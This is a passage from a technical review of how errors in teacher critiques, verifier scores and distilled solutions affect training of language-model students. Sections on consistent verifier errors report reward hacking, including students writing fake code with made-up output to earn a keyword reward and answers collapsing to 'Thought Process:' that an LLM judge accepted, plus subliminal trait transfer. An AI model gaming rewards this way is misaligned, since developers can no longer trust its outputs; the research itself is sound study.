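Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the problem of changing teachers. They built three training sets from about 10,000 problems, with the same student answers and the same corrections, and varied only the critique. The first set kept the real critiques. The second replaced every critique with the same vague sentence, a statement that the answer was incorrect and a request for a corrected solution. The third used real critiques of other problems. The scores are averages over three training runs.

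| Critique | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Vague | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| About another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

The student, apparently Llama-3.1-8B, scored 22.5% on AMC23 before training. Vague critiques therefore removed about half of the gain on that test, and irrelevant ones left the student worse than before training, even though it learned to write the same corrections. On GSM8K, which the student could already do well, it scored about 85.6% after training on any of the three sets.

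These differences are less certain than they look. On AMC23, the averages correspond to about 12.7, 10.7 and 7.3 problems out of 40. Repeating the training three times reduces the effect of luck in training, but every run is tested on the same 40 problems. If two students' results differ on a quarter of the problems, the choice of problems alone gives the gap between their scores a margin of error of about 15 points. The order is the same on all three tests, though, and on MATH-500 the advantage of relevant critiques over vague ones is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Relevant critiques therefore probably help, but the evidence that irrelevant ones do more harm than vague ones is weaker.

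The experiment also leaves out the most worrying kind of flaw, a critique that is plausible but wrong. In the marble problem, a critique about car photos is easy to recognise as out of place, but the claim that the third jar holds a quarter of the *second* jar is about the right problem and could reinforce the error of a student that has misread the question in the same way. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues kept the corrections the same throughout, so the results don't measure the damage from false corrections that follow false critiques.

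### How readily a model follows false feedback

An early prompting experiment suggests how a false critique can lead to a false correction. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a color. A program checked each attempt and named a connected pair that broke the rule. GPT-4 gave that pair different colors in 94% of 1,066 cases. In another version, the program deliberately flagged a pair that was already correct, and GPT-4 "fixed" that pair in 94% of 1,083 cases.

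GPT-4 acted on false complaints about as often as on true ones. The true ones didn't help much either. GPT-4 solved 16% of the networks in one attempt and about 40% with up to 15 rounds of feedback, but it did about as well when the program only told it to try again as when the program listed every error. Fifteen separate attempts with no feedback also contained a right answer about 40% of the time. Newer models may be better at rejecting false complaints, but this result is a reason not to count on the model that writes the correction to catch a mistake in the critique.

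Kapusuzoglu and colleagues argue that their students resist bad critiques, and they offer three pieces of evidence. In the first, an experiment with 25,000 items, they varied the mixture of right and wrong student answers. An even mixture averaged 39.9%, compared with 38.6% for only right answers and 36.8% for only wrong ones. They describe this as robustness to critique quality, but a critique that approves a right answer is just as accurate as one that faults a wrong answer. The experiment shows that students benefit from seeing both kinds, but it does not test the effect of false critiques.

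For the second, they gave trained and untrained models nonsensical critiques of test problems. In the example they print, the problem asks for the smallest positive integer divisible by five distinct primes, and the critique brings in the quadratic formula. The untrained Llama got lost in lists of multiples, while the trained one ignored the critique and reached 2,310. This is one absurd critique, given after training had ended, when the student would normally get no critique.

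The third is a large check of the training data, in which another model graded 20,000 critiques for how informative and specific they were, but not for whether they were correct. A critique that confidently and wrongly put 40 marbles in the third jar would still score well, because it names a step, gives exact numbers and suggests a fix. Lan and colleagues' test of whether a critique leads to better revisions would have been a more useful measure.

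### Mistakes with perfect corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, ensured that the corrections contained no errors by having a program write the problems, the mistakes and the corrections. The problems resemble school word problems with many linked quantities. Before some steps of a solution, the program inserted an attempt to calculate a quantity that couldn't be worked out yet, then a marker meaning "go back", then a correct step. In the marble problem, this would be like starting on the total, stopping, and working out the second jar first.

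The models trained on this text from the start, and all of them saw the same amount of it. On the hardest problems of one set, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free solutions to 94% when the program inserted a mistake before half of the steps. Across all the test sets, the average rose as follows:

| Chance of a mistake before each step | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% |
| 5% | 93.3% |
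| 10% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 97.5% |

So training text can contain many mistakes and still be better than clean text, provided that a correct step always follows. The models also did not learn to make mistakes habitually. When the training text had a 20% chance of a mistake before each step, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The inserted mistakes varied at random, like the errors in the previous section, so a correct step was still the most likely next step at any point.

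Ye and colleagues also made fake mistakes by inserting a later step from the same solution too early. These worked nearly as well in their setting, so the mistakes didn't have to be realistic. This is only partly reassuring for a developer who uses a teacher model, because the student already makes mistakes on its own, and the teacher's errors are in the corrections, which have to be right.

The same work shows that small errors in judgement add up quickly. Before trying the new training text, the researchers had a detector check each step as a model solved problems, and the model had to redo any step the detector flagged. The detector was 99% accurate, but it raised the model's accuracy on the hardest problems in that set only from 78% to 80%, while a perfect detector raised it much more. If a solution needs 20 checks and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of solutions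 will have at least one wrong check.

These results may not fully apply to the methods in this report, which mostly start from an existing model. When Ye and colleagues took a model trained on error-free solutions and updated only a small set of added parameters, it did not learn to correct itself well. Updating all its parameters worked, but needed about as much training as training a new model from scratch.

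### How a wrong score differs from a wrong explanation

Researchers have studied errors in scores much more systematically than errors in critiques. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the student makes several attempts at a problem, and a verifier gives each one a score of 1 or 0. The verifier can be a program or another model. A common method then calculates each attempt's advantage,

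A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation,

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose a student makes four attempts at the marble problem and gets 260, 260, 180 and 180. With correct scores, the two right attempts have an advantage of +1 each and the two wrong ones −1 each. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of the 180s, the three accepted attempts get about +0.58 each and the rejected one −1.73. Training now encourages one wrong attempt, but the advantages still add up to +1.15 for 260 and −1.15 for 180, compared with +2 and −2 under correct scores, so the mistake weakens the signal without reversing it.

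A wrong explanation can teach the student a new mistake, whereas a wrong score can only encourage or discourage what the student already writes. For example, the critique that puts 40 marbles in the third jar leads to 280, an answer the student never gave. No neighboring attempts offset this kind of mistake. However, the mistakes in a fixed set of critiques stay the same throughout training, while a student learning from scores keeps producing new attempts and can discover which kinds of wrong answer the verifier accepts.

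### How many wrong scores a student can tolerate

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a simple threshold for random errors. Let a be the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts and b the share of right attempts that it rejects. Right attempts then score 1 − b on average and wrong attempts score a, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b.

The student learns when J is above zero, but more slowly as J shrinks. At zero the score contains no information about correctness, and below zero the student learns to give wrong answers. A critic that misjudged 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would have a J of 0.6. That would be enough for the student to learn if the critic's mistakes were random and the student used only its verdicts.

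Experiments partly agree. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers. The table gives some of the results they collected from experiments in which researchers reversed scores at random.

| Scores reversed | J | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15%, in whole groups of attempts | 0.7 or more | Within 2 points of training with correct scores |
| 10%, attempt by attempt | 0.8 | 3.0 to 4.7 points lost |
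| 30%, question by question, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | Collapse |
| 40%, question by question, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct scores |
| 50%, question by question | 0 | No learning |

The Llama result does not fit the theory, which predicts only slower learning at a J of 0.4. In a programming task, wrongly accepted attempts did more harm than wrongly rejected ones. With J at 0.3, students scored 14.6 when most of the errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

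*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two error rates separately, also in programming. The best average score a student reached during training was 0.892 when both rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. These are mostly single runs, and reporting only each run's peak hides some of the damage. At 50% the scores used for training are random, so 0.781 presumably reflects what the student could already do and some luck in picking the peak. According to Gupta and Joshi, training on scores from a real 4-billion-parameter verifier in the same study reached a best result of only 0.704, which is worse than training on random scores if the runs are comparable.

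Wrong reference answers are also more damaging than random reversals. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that students did 8–10% worse on mathematics when trained with wrong answers than with correct ones. The wrong answers came from a model's own mistakes, so the student would often have earned a score of 1 by making a mistake it was already prone to. In a task of writing database queries, real annotation errors lowered performance by 5–12%. Some earlier work had suggested that students learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys, but Zhu and Kang rechecked such data and found correct answers mixed in.

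The review also includes an experiment in which language models judged the attempts. Judges that were right 81% of the time or less made a student worse than it was before training, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. Random errors at a rate of 19% should only have slowed the student's learning, so the judges' errors probably had a pattern.

### Errors in a consistent direction

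In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained students to add and subtract long decimal numbers, with scores from verifiers built to have known patterns of error. With correct scores, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% slowed the improvement but did not change final accuracy much.

Consistently rejecting certain correct answers was also fairly harmless. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. A Qwen student learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

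A verifier that consistently accepted wrong answers did lasting damage to the student's training. When it accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the student learned to get close and then stopped improving. By about the 50th training step, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so all attempts got the same score and the student had nothing more to learn from.

The researchers then halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the students ended up worse. In the marble problem, it would be like accepting anything from 260 to 286 instead of 234 to 286. Narrowing the range this way rewards students for guessing high instead of for being roughly right.

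Other verifiers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Rewarding "Certainly" left a student with 64.3% accuracy, because it added the word before reasoning that was mostly sound. Rewarding "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when training used correct scores. The student had begun writing fake code and making up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the student used the rewarded word before training and whether attempts containing it tended to be right. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly.

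Scores from a perfect verifier at every tenth step were enough to rescue most of the students that had stopped improving, but the students that collapsed needed them at every second step.

Real verifiers' consistent errors are sometimes less destructive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a coding benchmark's ordinary test programs, which accept some faulty code. According to Gupta and Joshi, this inflated scores during training but did not reduce the student's accuracy on new problems, and the wrongly accepted code did not become more common over 800 steps. The outcome was sometimes much worse when language models were the judges. In one experiment, 94% of a student's answers shrank to the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted.

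A student that learns from a fixed set of written critiques can't search for loopholes like this, but it can still learn a mistake the teacher keeps repeating. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 critiques and counted the flawed ones, but did not measure how many repeated the same mistake.

### Students that improve whatever the feedback

Some students improve even when the feedback is worthless, which makes flawed feedback look better than it is. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random scores and 29.1 when trained with correct ones. Llama and OLMo students gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but Qwen may have already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

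This is the same student that gained 24.8 points on MATH from GPT-4o's flawed critiques. Copying WebInstruct's answers gave it only 3.6 points on that test, so it doesn't improve this much with just any training. But some of its gain may have come from abilities that almost any suitable training would have brought out. For Wang and colleagues' DeepSeek-Math-7B student, GPT-4o's critiques raised the average from 20.3% to 27.5%, and GPT-4o's own answers raised it to 24.0%, so the advantage of critiques over answers was about half as large as for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

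## What the student copies besides correct answers

A worked solution contains both an answer and a way of working, which includes the length of the solution, the order of its steps, and whether the writer checks results and goes back after a mistake. Two solutions to the marble problem can both end in 260, even if one goes straight through the sums and the other first gets 180, notices the missing jar and redoes the last step. Supervised fine-tuning makes all of this text more probable, so the student learns the working habits along with the answer. Researchers can separate the two by corrupting one and leaving the other unchanged.

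### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 solutions to hard mathematics problems, all with the right final answer, from a teacher called QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these solutions and on altered versions of them. They also trained it on an equal number of the teacher's solutions with wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, in percent.

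| Training solutions | Average |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 54.2 |
| Right answers, unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Reasoning steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5 |

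(The paper gives the untrained average as 56.7%, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

Training on wrong answers lowered the student's score by 3.2 points, but most of that drop comes from three problems on AIME 2024, so it could be due to chance. Shuffling the reasoning steps lowered the score by ten points, with drops on all four tests. The researchers altered only the reasoning and left the final solution at the end of each text intact. The student trained with all the reasoning steps deleted therefore still had thousands of correct short solutions to copy, yet it scored lower than before training.

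The paper's subtitle goes too far in saying that structure matters and content doesn't, because replacing every digit ruined the student's performance. The result at 70% has a simpler explanation. If 70% of the digits are each replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong one only 7%. A student can average out these random errors, but when every digit is random, there is nothing left to learn.

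Coherent steps aren't always necessary for correct answers either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used very small models and the same kind of program-written school problems as Ye and colleagues. Models trained on solution steps swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid solution, but they still answered 82% of problems like those in their training data correctly. They had probably learned to answer the question without using the written steps. A student can't rely on that as easily when facing new competition problems, which may be why incoherent steps hurt performance so much in the larger experiment.

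### Wrong solutions in other subjects

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics, programming and a number puzzle. Gemma-2-27B wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the researchers picked one that ended in the right answer and one that didn't. For programming, a wrong solution was code that ran but failed a test. They trained smaller students on the solutions with right answers, on those with wrong answers, or on correct solutions written by people. The table shows each student's best accuracy during training, in percent.

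| Student and task | Human solutions | Teacher's wrong solutions | Teacher's right solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH-500 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, programming | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |
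| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | – | 21 | 38 |

Training on the teacher's wrong solutions worked better than training on correct human ones in every comparison, though some of the leads are tiny. On the programming test, which has 200 tasks, a three-point lead is six tasks. But right solutions worked better than wrong ones everywhere except GSM8K, and about twice as well in Countdown, which asks for a target number made from three or four given numbers, each used once. A nearly right solution is of little use in Countdown because one wrong operation misses the target.

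Whether the final answer is right is also a poor guide to the quality of a solution. The researchers read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six of them. They also read ten with right answers, and four were fundamentally flawed.

They then asked the teacher for solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these into the right-answer data for Gemma-2-2B. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell steadily:

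| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Accuracy matters a lot when the whole solution is wrong and not just its last line. When a quarter of the training data was bad, the student lost nearly half of its gain over the 12% it scored before training. Chandra and colleagues describe this result as tolerance of bad data because the student still matched one trained on human solutions.

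The paper attributes the weak results with human solutions to students learning more easily from text that resembles their own. When the teacher reworded the human solutions without changing the mathematics, Gemma-2-2B rose from 17% to 20% on MATH-500. Gemma-2-9B rose from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached with the teacher's own correct solutions. The rewording made the text only slightly more predictable to the student, though, so something else may have helped too. Familiar text is clearly not enough, because the thoroughly flawed solutions were about as predictable to the student as the good ones.

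Wrong answers may also do little harm when training mainly prompts a model to use a way of working it has already learned. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), training on 50 solutions with wrong answers brought out a model's reasoning about as well as training on 50 with right answers. Fifty examples can't teach much mathematics, so the model had probably learned this way of working beforehand.

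### When filtering doesn't pay

If students can learn from wrong answers, removing those answers may not be worth the loss of data. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OpenThoughts*. For each filter, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied the filter, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the answers that remained. With mathematics data, the student scored 64.8% on the mathematics tests after training on a random selection of answers, 61.4% after training on answers that a GPT model had approved, and 65.6% after training on all 63,200.

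The best filters for programming and science didn't check correctness. The programming filter was a simple classifier trained to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers from those of the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and the science filter kept the longest answers. Neither did much better than keeping every answer, so Guha and colleagues left filtering out of their final recipe. They used 16 answers to each question instead, which should also help the student average out the teacher's random errors.

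Outcome checks may still be useful despite this result. The GPT filter relied on a model's judgement, not on reference answers. DeepSeek-R1 was also a strong teacher, and a filter has little to remove if most answers are already right. Filtering would presumably matter more with a weak teacher or a task like Countdown.

Filtering can also remove the most instructive examples. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a student trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, and one trained on only the 421 with right answers scored 43.3%. The gap is two problems, and the first student had more than twice as much data. But the filter had mainly removed long attempts at difficult problems, the same loss of coverage that An and colleagues saw with GPT-4.

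*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) found a similar trade-off outside mathematics, in multiple-choice questions about dates. The teacher's reasoning was faulty in 28% of its solutions with right answers. Students trained after those solutions were removed by hand did 5–11% worse than students trained on all the solutions with right answers. The stricter filter left fewer examples, and the paper concludes that quantity can outweigh quality.

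### More accurate teachers with weaker students

Guha and colleagues also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of questions from Indian engineering entrance exams. With mathematics data, QwQ-32B's student scored 71.6% on the mathematics tests and DeepSeek-R1's scored 64.8%. With programming data, QwQ-32B's student scored 29.5% on the programming tests and DeepSeek-R1's scored 27.2%.

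In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with many more teacher-student pairs. They had 11 teachers each solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, trained five students on each teacher's solutions, and repeated the whole process three times. The table shows six of the teachers and three of the students, with average accuracy (in percent) on four mathematics tests.

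| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Llama-3.1-8B student | Qwen2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 30.6 |

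GPT-OSS-120B scored 17 points higher than Magistral-Small, but all five students learned more from Magistral-Small. The smallest teacher in the study, with 4 billion parameters, was the best for Llama-3.1-8B, narrowly ahead of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion. A teacher from the student's own model family may help, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Llama did well with several Qwen teachers.

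These teachers differ in many ways. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, came closer to changing only one. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B as teachers and penalised one of them for long answers. The two had almost the same average score over ten mathematics tests, 58.98% and 58.92%, but the penalised version's answers were about 14% shorter. They then used each teacher to guide a Qwen3-4B student, by a method in which the teacher's token probabilities adjust how strongly the student's successful attempts count. The student started at 46.33% and reached 58.96% with the ordinary teacher and 56.88% with the penalised one.

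The student of the terse teacher did worse on nine of the ten tests. On two of those, AIME 2026 and the HMMT competition, the terse teacher was more accurate than the other teacher, but its student scored 4 to 5 points lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that short solutions leave out steps that a smaller model still needs to write down. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of teachers, and the length penalty may have changed more than the length of the solutions.

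### Measuring whether a teacher suits a student

Yang and colleagues wanted to predict which teacher would suit which student without training on every combination. Choosing solutions to which the student already assigns high probability leaves it little to learn, because it would have written them anyway. But solutions to which it assigns very low probability are hard to learn from.

Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, combines two numbers for each token. The surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability that the student gives the token. The rank is the token's place in the student's list of possible next tokens, with 1 for the most probable. For a whole solution,

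ratio = sum of ranks / sum of surprisals,

with ranks above 100 counted as 100. A low ratio is good. It means that the text often surprises the student but that the tokens are still among its leading candidates.

Suppose the student is about to write the last sum of the marble problem. It gives "160" a probability of 85% and "80" a probability of 10%, which ranks second. A correction that starts with "80" has a surprisal of 2.3, so its ratio of rank to surprisal is 2/2.3, or about 0.9. A correction that starts with "160" has a ratio of about 6 because it adds almost no new information. If the teacher starts with an unusual symbol that the student ranks 90th, at a probability of 0.05%, the ratio is about 12.

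For each student, the researchers ranked the 11 teachers by this ratio and by how well the student did after training. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.86, compared with 0.23 when they ranked teachers by the teacher's own score, 0.33 by the share of right answers in the training data, and 0.49 by surprisal alone. A sample of 200 solutions per teacher was enough to get the same result.

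The researchers also used the ratio to choose the best of 33 solutions to each problem, three from each teacher. The Qwen3-14B student trained on these solutions scored 78.6%, compared with 70.2% when trained on randomly chosen solutions and 77.4% when trained on solutions from the best single teacher. Four of the five students scored higher with this method than with any single teacher.

I would be careful with the low figure for accuracy, because all 11 teachers scored between 71% and 92%. Accuracy would probably predict much more if some had scored 30%. The 0.86 depends on the cap on ranks, and a cap of 50 lowers it to 0.70. All the training data was mathematics. Yang and colleagues think the ratio could work for other text but haven't tested it.

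### Corrections fitted to the student

A teacher that writes corrections can adapt to a student more directly, because it works from the student's own mistake. Zhu and colleagues had their teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, continue from the student's last correct step, and they added two further adjustments.

The student first tried each problem five times. A failure counted as stubborn if at least three attempts failed and at least 80% of the wrong answers were the same, as they would be for a student that nearly always answers 180 to the marble problem. The teacher then had to address that misconception from several angles. If the wrong answers were scattered, the teacher supplied a complete solution method. If the student failed only once or twice, the teacher changed as little as possible. This applies the distinction between systematic and random errors to the student's mistakes instead of the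 teacher's.

For each problem, the researchers took the corrections that reached the right answer and kept the one the student was most likely to reproduce. They judged this by only the first eight sentences after the student's mistake. Once the mistake is corrected, the later steps are easy to predict whichever correction the student follows, so including them would make the corrections harder to compare.

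The table shows how a Llama-3.1-8B student did with different versions of the data, as average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training data | Average |
|---|---|
| Teacher's own solutions, written without seeing the student's attempt | 75.9% |
| Tailored corrections, one right one picked at random | 76.6% |
| Tailored corrections, most probable as a whole | 77.3% |
| Tailored corrections, most probable first steps | 79.0% |
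| Minimal corrections for every kind of failure, most probable first steps | 72.9% |

Corrections can be worse training material than the teacher's own solutions. When the teacher made minimal repairs to every mistake, the student scored three points lower than when it trained on those solutions. Much of the benefit came from matching the kind of correction to the kind of failure. These results mostly come from single training runs, but the full method's scores varied by only about 0.4 points between runs, so the larger gaps are probably real.

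Choosing the most probable first steps doesn't necessarily conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that the most predictable solutions aren't the best. Every correction here departed from something the student had got wrong, so even the most predictable one contained something new. The preference for probable steps may still have a drawback, since the student scored 46.2% on MATH, the hardest of the five tests, against 48.8% for a rival method. Zhu and colleagues mention that the teacher may have produced too few usable corrections for difficult problems.

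They also trained their other student, DeepSeek-Math-7B, with a newer teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The student scored 81.0%, compared with 80.6% with the original teacher, a difference that could be due to chance. In another test, they moved the point where scoring began on 12% of the problems with a preserved opening, about as often as their audit had found the teacher misplacing the first error. Accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 79.7%, so the selection tolerates misplaced boundaries, although this test doesn't measure the harm from teaching a faulty step.

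A teacher can also help by choosing what the student practises. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* by He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o-mini identified the skills missing from a student's failed solutions. In one case, the student handled the geometry of an ellipse correctly but failed to solve the resulting equation. It needed practice solving equations, but a method based on question similarity produced another question about ellipses.

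Training the student, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a general pool of solutions to MATH problems raised its accuracy on MATH from 44.0% to 45.2%. Training it on questions from the same pool that targeted skills it lacked raised accuracy to 51.5%, while choosing questions similar to the ones it had failed raised it to 46.0%. The solutions came from the same source in all three cases, so the extra gain came from identifying the missing skills, not from more accurate solutions.

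### Style without ability

A student can copy the style of good reasoning without reasoning better. Li and colleagues found that a student trained on solutions with two-thirds of the steps deleted used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as before. Its answers were nine times as long, but its accuracy was 53.5%, about the same as without training. After training on solutions with shuffled steps, the student began more than 92% of its answers with a word like "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Removing every sentence with such words from otherwise intact solutions did little harm, and the student still scored 63.0%.

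The student may also copy the teacher's weaknesses. QwQ-32B-Preview scored only 19.1% on a test of grade-school mathematics in several languages. After training on 17,000 of its solutions, the student fell from 42.3% to 33.0% on that test. But the student fell almost as far, to 33.7%, after training on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, so the drop may be a side effect of narrow training rather than something copied from QwQ. On instruction following, QwQ scored 42.5%, but the student dropped only from 78.7% to 75.8%.

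A student can also copy the conciseness of its training solutions. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, models trained on solutions without unnecessary steps wrote solutions without them too, but this changed substantially when the training solutions contained valid but unnecessary steps. A concise solution therefore doesn't prove that the student worked out which steps it needed.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

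A student can pick up some of its teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiments and examines when the effect occurs. In the experiments, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal and have it continue lists of random numbers. They throw out any reply containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may name the teacher's.

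Nief and colleagues found that whether a student picks up a teacher's preference from numbers the teacher generated depends heavily on the training method. They trained students with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, and varied the rank, the setting that determines how many are added. A Qwen2.5-7B student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

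The effect also depends on the system prompt, the instruction that comes before a conversation. The 50.4% came from tests that used the same default prompt as training, which identifies the model as Qwen. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. When training and testing both used a prompt naming ChatGPT, it reached 97.9% at rank 8. The effect appeared in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

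Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile, and it's probably a minor risk for most critique data, because the teacher is usually a different model rather than a copy of the student with an added instruction. But developers often use LoRA and keep the same system prompt throughout. The original experiments also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it isn't clear how far the explanation extends. Checking outcomes doesn't protect against the effect, since a correction can carry such a trait and still have the right answer.

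### A bound on more than accuracy

The claim that a teacher's quality limits the student's gain is useful only if a developer can measure quality before training. Defining "quality" to include everything that makes feedback useful, such as clear steps, a suitable length and a familiar style, would save the claim only by making it true by definition, because any teacher whose feedback helps less than expected would then count as low quality.

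Accuracy describes only the teacher, and it misses a great deal once teachers are reasonably good. The rank-surprisal ratio, which is measured for a teacher and student together, was a better predictor in the one large test so far. DeepSeek-R1 was the third-best of the 11 teachers for Qwen3-14B but the seventh-best for Qwen2.5-3B, so a teacher does not set the same ceiling for all its students. A developer can also improve the match without a more accurate teacher, for example by rewording solutions or choosing among several corrections. A better match won't help when the reasoning is wrong from start to finish, as in the thoroughly flawed solutions.

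## Teachers that score the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation avoids much of the mismatch between a teacher's text and a student's, because the student writes the training text itself. The teacher doesn't correct the attempt. For each token, it only gives the probability that it would have written the same token at that point. The training signal is the gap between the two models' log-probabilities:

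A = log P_teacher(token | problem, text so far) − log P_student(token | problem, text so far).

Training makes a token more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative.

Suppose the student has calculated that the second and third jars hold 160 and 20 marbles, and it starts the final sum with "160", which it gives a probability of 85%. The teacher would usually start with the first jar's 80, and gives "160" only 10%. A is then log(0.10/0.85), or about −2.1, so training discourages "160" here. The student's next token is "+", which it gives a probability of 90%. The teacher gives it 95%, because a plus sign is the obvious next token after "160". A is about +0.05, so training on this token changes almost nothing.

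Averaged over many attempts, A is zero if the two models' probabilities match and negative if they don't. The size of this average is the reverse KL divergence, which training is meant to reduce to zero. *MOPD* (2026), which uses several teachers, also restricts A to a fixed range to keep training stable.

The formula has no reference answer, so training rewards agreement with the teacher whether the teacher is right or wrong. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the weaker of two 1.5-billion-parameter models scored the stronger one's attempts. The stronger model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell towards the weaker model's.

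### Why developers adopted it

A student that learns from a fixed set of teacher solutions trains on text that it would rarely write. At test time it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, which it has hardly seen in training. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts. The teacher scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole attempt.

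*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the method matches the accuracy of reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the compute. One of these is the 2025 technical report on Qwen3, whose result Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the same year in *On-Policy Distillation*.

Fu, Huang and colleagues also list GLM-5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the models whose reports describe this method or a close variant. Li and colleagues add the 2026 reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2.

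### When the teacher continues the student's mistake

The teacher has to be able to continue correctly from any point the student reaches. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, a study from October 2026, measures this as recoverability, which is how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a partly written solution. The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the student was a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone some on-policy distillation. The researchers took 150 right and 150 wrong attempts by the student, cut each at eight points from the start to about seven-eighths of the way through, and had the teacher continue from each cut 16 times.

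| Student's attempt | Teacher succeeds from the start | Teacher succeeds from the last cut |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | at least 93% | at least 93% |
| Wrong answer, problem the teacher usually solves | 82% | 29% |
| Wrong answer, problem the teacher usually fails | 14% | 5% |

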